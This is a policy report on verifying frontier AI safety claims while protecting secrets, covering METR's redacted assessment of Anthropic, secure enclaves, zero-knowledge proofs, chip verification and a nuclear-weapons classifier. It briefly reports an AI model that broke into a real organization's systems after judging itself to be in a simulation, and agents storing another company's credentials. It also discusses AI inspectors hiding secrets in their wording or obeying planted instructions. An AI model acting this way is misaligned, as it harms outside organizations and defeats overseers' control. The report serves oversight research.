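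Alignment weaknesses are harder to handle because attackers and defenders want the same details. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had broken into a real organization's systems after reasoning that it was in a simulation. An attacker could try to exploit this by telling an AI agent that a real company's network is a simulation. But other developers can use it to test their own models, and they could do little with a vaguer statement that the model sometimes misjudges its surroundings.

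Leaking ways to draw out a model's capabilities could directly increase the danger the inspector is there to reduce. For example, if an inspector learned which prompting would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest cyber range, and told a government that had stolen the weights, the stolen copy would become more dangerous. Training methods could leak in less obvious ways, since even compute logs can reveal a model's approximate size.

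Even loyal inspectors can leak information, because attackers can target them too. METR (2026), the evaluation organization, disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterward. An official inspectorate with records from every leading developer would be a more attractive target than METR, and perhaps than any single developer.

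### What rivals can safely share

The stakes rise when the inspector and the developer come from rival countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four risks of working together on safety research:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers can make them both safer and more useful.
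- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose other national secrets. Estimating how much damage AI hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure takes detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Examples | Main concerns | Rating |
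|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems; a rival may build in a way to cheat | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, shared definitions of an incident | Parties may bend standards to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | The same tools can advance capabilities or hide backdoors | More challenging |
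| Evaluations | Joint testing of models | Weapons tests can involve national security secrets | More challenging |

Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation in the two harder areas, and some work there carries little risk. General software for running evaluations, such as AISI's *Inspect*, probably exposes no national secrets.

Verification does well in this ranking because it usually confirms an existing claim, while an evaluation uncovers something new. A method for confirming the compute used in a training run would not help anyone build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, to guard against hidden ways to cheat.

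This favors a narrow security body, which would mostly check declared quantities, over one that also tests models. But the ranking covers joint research on methods, and using a method can reveal far more than designing it. Engineers from two countries could build a power meter together without seeing each other's data centers, but the inspectors who later installed it would see them. A verifier that needed evaluations to decide which models to guard would also face the risks of the harder category.

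In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of transfers of nuclear safety and security technology between rivals shows that sharing becomes difficult when the recipient cannot use the technology without sensitive know-how.

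Some AI protections are as easy to explain as an early permissive action link, a lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. A developer can advise a rival to encrypt saved copies of its weights, or to pause an AI agent after a severe alert, without revealing anything about its own models. But to explain how it trained a model to stop safely when a task is impossible, the developer would have to describe the data and rewards it used, and a rival could use much of that information to make its own models more capable.

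### When suspicion is enough

An inspectorate can lose access even if no one proves that it leaked information. In June 2010, Iran barred two IAEA inspectors from the country, accusing them of filing a false report and disclosing its contents early. The IAEA stood by the report and the inspectors. It could not force Iran to take them back, because safeguards agreements let a country object to individual inspectors.

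Iran's accusations later became more serious. In September 2012, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. He said explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit there the next morning. In June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iranian officials and state media accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel, including scientists' names.

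Iran had suffered sabotage and the murder of several nuclear scientists, but it did not publicly show that IAEA staff had supplied the information for either. The timing of the inspectors' request to visit Fordow is weak evidence, because they had their own reasons to check a plant after a power failure. Iran's enemies also had other ways to find out who its scientists were.

On June 25, 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into force on July 2, and the agency's inspectors left the country a few days later. The bombing, and Iran's anger that the agency had not condemned it, probably mattered more than the alleged leaks, so 2025 is not a clear example of suspicion ending inspections. The 2010 case is clearer, although the agency lost only two inspectors, not its access to the country.

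AI inspectors would be easy to accuse of leaks. If someone stole a model's weights a week after an inspection, the developer would suspect the inspectors, and the access logs might not be enough to clear them. A developer that wanted to end inspections could also make the accusation in bad faith. The inspectors' best defense would be to show that they had never seen the leaked material, so limiting what they see, with technical methods where those exist, protects them as well as the developer.

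### What secrecy keeps from others

OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for similar intrusions by its own models, which shows the value of open reporting. If OpenAI had told only a security agency, and the agency had classified the report, Anthropic might not have looked.

People need different amounts of detail from such reports. Other developers need to know how the failure happened so they can check their own systems for it. A regulator needs enough evidence to judge whether the developer's response is adequate, and researchers need data to test the explanation. Most citizens need only the conclusion and a good reason to believe it. Security officials can keep the most dangerous details secret and still serve most of these people, but a halt to public reports, like the one affecting US government tests, leaves all of them with less information.

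Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons as well. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access, and they publish their evidence and conclusions. The first major test of this arrangement was METR's study of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

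### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let the team use its models for free to analyze data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that lists what Anthropic shared, including measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

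Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected and controlled its own methods and conclusions. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models.

METR was quite uncertain about its estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The published evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

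| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

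METR also guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

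Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

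Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, including results from unreleased models. Those results matter because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. But readers cannot check the evidence that METR found most persuasive, so they have to trust METR's judgment on how large the acceleration is within a wide range, how much of it AI caused, and whether a bottleneck will soon slow it down.

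METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Redactions also make the evaluator's independence more important. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Readers could look for signs of bias in the analysis if the evidence were public, but most of the best evidence is hidden, so they have to judge METR by its reputation and by what it discloses about itself.

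METR could at least tell readers what they were missing. It had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so. A security inspectorate could adopt the same rule without revealing any secrets.

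### Would a summary have been enough?

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows that a summary can mislead even when its conclusion is right. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a summary of an internal survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026), which also had access to non-public material, criticized the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the published evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR states that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit the non-public evidence.

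Anthropic's next report, in August, had a public and a private version. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

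The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

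Still, METR's redacted assessment was detailed enough for Cotra to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that, based on its expectations, it had met the threshold. An informed reader can reach a conclusion from a good summary, but only someone with full access can check whether the summary is accurate.

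Legislators also want to check. Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

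Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. This is a good argument, since Anthropic's stated worry is that other developers will use the information. To refuse a confidential request on those grounds, the company would have to argue that the committee might leak the material, or that each additional reader adds too much risk. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in the public report as necessary for it to be released at all, but thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full version.

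### Is the fear of leaks overstated?

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate how much a disclosure would help their competitors. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Leading developers also hire from one another and work on many of the same problems, so each may already know much of what the others keep secret.

In late November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a kind of internal measurement that companies often keep private. This is some evidence that not every measurement of research progress has to stay secret.

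But a curve shows only that something worked. A rival could use estimates of how much particular algorithms improved, or of what is holding research back, to decide which experiments to try first. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, which suggests, but does not prove, that the leading developers do not all know the same things. Smaller companies and foreign laboratories probably know less. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's rivals already have the redacted material, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do without seeing it.

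METR, or another reviewer with full access, could judge each redaction by asking whether the information is already public or widely known, and whether a less precise version would be enough. The company could still make the final decision but would have to accept that the reviewer might publish an objection. This would work better if the reviewer did not depend on the company to invite it back.

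Time limits would also help with commercial secrets, because most lose value quickly. Anthropic could commit to publishing the withheld measurements after, say, a year, unless a reviewer agreed that they were still sensitive. Researchers could then check METR's work and learn how far to trust similar assessments. Publication would come too late to inform decisions about the models METR studied, which Anthropic would probably have replaced by then, so regulators would still need confidential access while the evidence was new.

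## Technical ways to check a claim without seeing the evidence

Confidential access still means that someone outside the company reads its secrets. Researchers in nuclear arms control have developed an alternative for inspecting warheads, called information barriers. An inspector confirming that a country is dismantling real warheads has to tell them from fakes, but a detailed measurement could reveal how to build a warhead. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided this problem by focusing on missiles and bombers. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that worry about leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

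### Information barriers for warheads

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain is barred from helping it acquire any, so the two teams had to work without exchanging anything about weapon design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) explains how the device works. A detector picks up gamma rays from the inspected object, and their energies show which isotopes of plutonium it contains. The electronics calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in weapons-grade material, and compare it with an agreed threshold. Inspectors learn only whether the object passed. In the version Hoibraten (2011) presented, a green light meant that fissile material was present and a red light meant that it was not.

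The team tried the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. In 2015 they still described it as a research tool.

The answer is useful only if both sides trust the device. The host, the country that owns the warhead, fears that the device will store or transmit the full measurement. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls the inspectors' checks authentication and the host's checks certification, and points out that certification gives the host a good opportunity to tamper. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present,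 and the host also stored it between uses.

Modern electronics make these checks harder, because a digital chip can contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that avoids this problem by using no digital parts. It has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to inspect, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

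The device tested by Kowitt and colleagues fires neutrons through an object and counts how many arrive in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one window and few of those in the other, so the ratio of the two counts depends on how much uranium-235 is present. Inspectors compare this ratio with that of a trusted reference object. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents them from working out the object's composition from the counts. In a trial, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, a difference of about six standard deviations. The device has not yet been tested on plutonium or on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

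They also suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the device and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors rigged two of ten copies, both would go unopened only one time in 45. A single rigged copy would go unopened one time in five, so the host would want more than ten copies or a better way to check the last two.

No country has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another country. AI governance can borrow a well-developed idea from warhead verification, but there is no record of how it works between rivals.

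### What the AI methods can establish

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation to explore how far the United States and China could work together on verifying AI. It then examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims. The paper describes approaches that rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity. Four of the main technical methods suit different claims.

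| Method | Claim it can establish | What both sides must trust | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in a secure enclave | This model gave these answers to this test | The chip maker, and that it will not collude with the cloud provider | Under 5% more computation, plus legal agreements and code review | Trials with a real commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular set of weights produced this output | The mathematics and the software that applies it | Far more computation than running the model | Research, mostly on models well below the frontier |
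| Verification hardware | These chips did only the declared kind of work | The design, manufacture and seals of the devices | Devices for thousands of chips | Mostly designs and early research |
| Jointly verified data center | Repeating the declared work gives the declared result | Joint control of the building and its chips | A guarded site with its own chips | Proposals |

### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

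A developer that sees test questions might train on them, even by accident, and make the score meaningless. An evaluator could avoid this by running the test on its own computers, but would then need the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to keep both the questions and the weights secret with an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud provider's staff cannot read it.

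The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave. The party that starts it can switch it off, but has no other special powers.
2. Each asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. Each uploads its secrets: the weights and the code that runs them on one side, the questions and the scoring code on the other.
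4. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this kind of work, tried an earlier version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible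 to the evaluators.

The next trial used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 27, 2026) that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure rather than about Gemini.

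An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the fingerprints. Some of Google's code also stayed closed to inspection, because replacing it with open code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, which was reasonable between willing partners, but a security verifier who suspected a developer of cheating would want a cloud the developer did not run and an independent check of the fingerprints.

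The enclave also hid less than a warhead barrier does. AVERI's staff could not see the weights, but they read and graded the model's answers. To give a security body only a pass or fail, the parties would have to agree on grading software and run it inside the enclave too. Grading by software is fairly easy for a cyber test and harder for an essay about a pathogen.

Enclaves help ensure that the right model is tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) suggests requiring the weights in the enclave to match those the developer trained or deployed, which could catch a developer that submitted a weaker version. MIRI also warns that current chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and a state that extracted a chip's secret numbers could forge its signature.

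Larger models will make the job harder. The trial ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the 690-gigabyte model in the earlier examples would need at least nine. The timing of traffic between chips could also leak information about the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of chips next.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves, and a published design by Anthropic, as signs that the approach is becoming practical. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), published on March 27, describes an agreement between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined to work on evaluations in which models, data or tests must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security. The announcement gives the aims of the research but no trial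 results.

For now, CAISI's evaluations depend more on trusted people than on technical methods. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often on models with their protections reduced or removed, and that its agreements support testing in classified environments.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

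A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) adapts the idea to comparing warheads. For AI, a developer would first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It would then run the model and produce a mathematical proof that those weights turned a given input into a given output. An inspector can check the proof with relatively little computation, and a developer that used different weights would have almost no chance of producing a valid one.

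Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is right in principle, but the computation required is a serious obstacle. Suppose that producing a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as running the model. A 1,000-token answer from the model in the earlier example, with 690 billion active parameters, would take one chip about 3.5 seconds at 40% utilization. Proving it would take nearly an hour, which may be acceptable for a few important answers. Even if proving a full training run took only ten times as much computation as the training, the developer would need its 20,000 chips for 900 days to prove a 90-day run.

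Rivals might still find such proofs attractive because the proofs do not require them to trust a chip maker. But the developer usually has to run the calculation itself, so it would see the test questions. The proof also applies only to the weights in the commitment, so it cannot show that the public is using the same weights or that the developer has no other model.

### Verification hardware and a shared data center

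Inspectors have to monitor the chips to find undeclared models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers with a separate data center that the parties verify together and use for confidential calculations.

Baker and colleagues describe three forms the hardware could take: security features inside AI chips, taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Features inside the chips could give the most precise view of what the chips did, but the parties would have to trust the suppliers and might have to replace insecure chips. Inspectors could add some taps and sensors to existing data centers. Baker and colleagues would use all three along with whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, so that a cheat who defeated one method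 would still face the others.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. Both would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they estimated that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then retrofitted to existing chips. Two years later, Shih and colleagues still thought that identifying practical arrangements would require more research and testing.

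Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which a security body could enforce without seeing code, test results or safety findings. A data center would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. At 10% utilization, 128 chips running the example model would write about 9,000 tokens a second, or roughly 40 kilobytes of text. Training across many groups requires far more traffic. Even over a link 100 times faster than that text needs, sending one byte for each of 690 billion parameters would take two days, and training involves many thousands of such exchanges. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would make large training runs inefficient but not impossible.

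The shared data center would check the work that developers declare. Inspectors would choose random segments of a training run, repeat each one from the saved weights and data, and learn only whether the result matched. Suppose a developer divides its 90-day run into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes and falsifies 1% of them. Inspectors who repeated 300 random segments would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one falsified segment. Repeating those 300 segments would take 3% of the original computation, or 600 chips for 90 days.

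Inspectors may select a false segment and still not recognize it as false, because repeated calculations can differ slightly even when everyone is honest. They need a way to separate harmless differences from cheating. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to detect code and data that a developer designed to pass such partial checks.

The physical site may be even harder, because each side would have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the building or its chips. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

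### The nuclear-weapons classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had to work together on safety without sharing all their secrets. The NNSA knows which questions would help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has users' conversations, which it must keep private. On August 21, 2025, they announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

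NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process. They could therefore test the classifier without the NNSA sharing classified material or Anthropic sharing real conversations.

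The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were about nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably only about 80 were harmless. With no errors in 80 attempts, the true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.6%. Worrying conversations are far rarer in real use than in the test, so at that rate most flagged conversations would be harmless.

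Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that mentioned nuclear weapons. A second system summarized flagged conversations in groups, so it had more context and correctly identified these conversations as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who did not know it was running.

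This arrangement requires more trust than a warhead barrier. Anthropic has to trust that the NNSA's list covers the important dangers, and the NNSA has to trust Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs on real users. It still worked well enough to use, probably because both organizations wanted it to succeed, but a security inspector could not assume that much goodwill.

### How much a pass-or-fail answer reveals

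Even a perfect barrier reveals something, because the inspector learns the answer. A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It reveals less if the inspector could already predict it, averaging about 0.08 bits when one result was 99% certain in advance.

One bit cannot expose a model's weights, which contain about 5.5 trillion bits in the example model at one byte per parameter. Smaller secrets are easier to extract. If a model scored 73.4 out of 100 on a secret test, an inspector who may choose a new threshold after each answer could use repeated questions to find the score.

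| Question | Answer | The score lies between |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at least 50? | Yes | 50 and 100 |
| Is it at least 75? | No | 50 and 75 |
| Is it at least 62.5? | Yes | 62.5 and 75 |
| Is it at least 68.75? | Yes | 68.75 and 75 |
| After six more questions | | 73.34 and 73.44 |

Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 100 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.1. The inspector then knows the score almost exactly, although no single answer revealed it. With ten evenly spaced thresholds chosen in advance, the inspector would learn the score only to within about nine points. With one fixed threshold, asking ten times about the same score would reveal no more than asking once.

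The same trick works on other secrets. If a model has between 1 and 256 layers, eight questions are enough to find the number. An inspector who could choose which test questions to count might also work out exactly where the model's weaknesses lie. Several rules follow for anyone designing a barrier:

- Fix the test and the thresholds in advance. Kowitt and colleagues would have the parties settle the time windows, the length of the measurement and the statistical test by negotiation. An AI evaluator could keep its questions secret but lodge a fingerprint of them beforehand, so that nobody could change them later.
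- Limit the number of answers about each model, and count the answers to all inspectors together. Otherwise two inspectors with five questions each could combine what they learned.
- Limit retests as well, to protect the inspectors. If a forbidden model passes by luck 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.
- Release results at a set time. If a result arrives as soon as the test ends, the delay may show how quickly the model solved it.
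- Attach each answer to a fingerprint of the weights, so that a developer cannot use one model's pass for another.

Even a few bits can reveal a lot. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Readers would have learned much more if it had also said whether the speed-up was above 1.9. The parties therefore have to consider what a rival could learn from each answer, as well as how many answers to allow.

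These rules also make a barrier less flexible. AI evaluators may need to change a threshold as their methods improve, but testing an old model against each new threshold reveals up to one more bit of information. Revising the threshold once a year would probably be harmless, but letting inspectors revise it during a visit would bring back the original problem.

### When nobody knows the right question

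A barrier suits a claim that the parties can state exactly, such as that a training run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP or that a model failed a certain cyber test. Many of the claims a security verifier checks have this form, but much of safety assessment does not. METR's team could not have written all its questions about Anthropic's research in advance. Someone investigating OpenAI's agents in June 2026 probably would not have asked whether the agents were storing another company's credentials in an outside account.

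Evaluators have to decide what to look at as they go. In 2026, AISI released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an AI agent's work, choose what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. If they saw only a pass or fail from the same test, they would have nothing to interpret and could not tell whether a model that failed had tried to pass.

In a 2010 warhead inspection exercise at a British weapons laboratory, Norwegian inspectors had to plan how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier. Their British hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not rule out that the hosts might fool the detector, so they never developed a suitable plan for using it. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors need a lot of background information before they can judge how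 far to trust a single measurement.

### Investigating inside the barrier

Supporters of these methods can reply that an inspector could work inside the barrier. The inspector could be a mutually trusted AI system of the kind Scher and Thiergart suggest. Both parties would approve the system and load it into an enclave with the model, its transcripts and its training records. The inspector could then investigate anything suspicious, report its conclusion and be erased, along with everything it had read.

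Using an AI system as the inspector would deal with the need for follow-up questions, but its conclusion has to be narrow. If it must choose among 16 agreed findings, it reveals at most four bits. A page of free text could carry thousands, including secrets a dishonest system had hidden in the wording. The parties would also have to agree on who trained the inspector and ensure that it did not obey instructions hidden in the records it read.

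Human inspectors could do something similar now by reading the evidence in a guarded room, leaving their notes behind and reporting only an agreed finding. METR's assessment came close to this, although METR published far more than a single finding. People are less likely than an AI system to follow instructions planted in a text file, and governments have long experience of vetting people. But inspectors cannot erase what they remember, and a training method may be simple enough to memorise.

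Both kinds of inspector could give different people different amounts of detail. The developer could receive a full account of what was wrong with its model, except for any secret test questions, since the rest would be its own information. A regulator could read more of the account in confidence than a security body, which would receive only one of the agreed findings. The safety staff would then have what they needed to fix the model, without the security inspectors learning how it failed.

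Outsiders would still have to accept a judgment they could not check. Researchers at King's College London, who studied inspection exercises with Norway and the United Kingdom, distinguish between confidence, which comes from evidence, and trust, which is a belief about someone's motives. A simple measuring device can give both sides confidence even if they distrust each other. More of the assurance has to come from trust when an inspector exercises judgment.

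The parties could test the inspector by planting violations in sample records and counting how many it found. If it found all 59 planted violations, they could be about 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of similar ones. A real cheat would try to make its violation as unlike the samples as possible, so the parties would have to keep inventing new samples.

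## How governments have divided the work so far

Governments have begun to divide the testing of models, though none yet inspects weights and chips the way the IAEA inspects plutonium. The United States went furthest in 2026, when it put an intelligence agency in charge of one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation and told its civilian testers to stop publishing their own.

### Executive Order 14409

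President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with defending computer networks against hackers who use AI, but one section concerns frontier models. That section gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to act. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testers at CAISI, got only a consulting role.

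The three agencies had to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is covered.
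2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order creates no licensing or approval requirement. A developer can decline to take part, and could apparently release a model even if the government objected.

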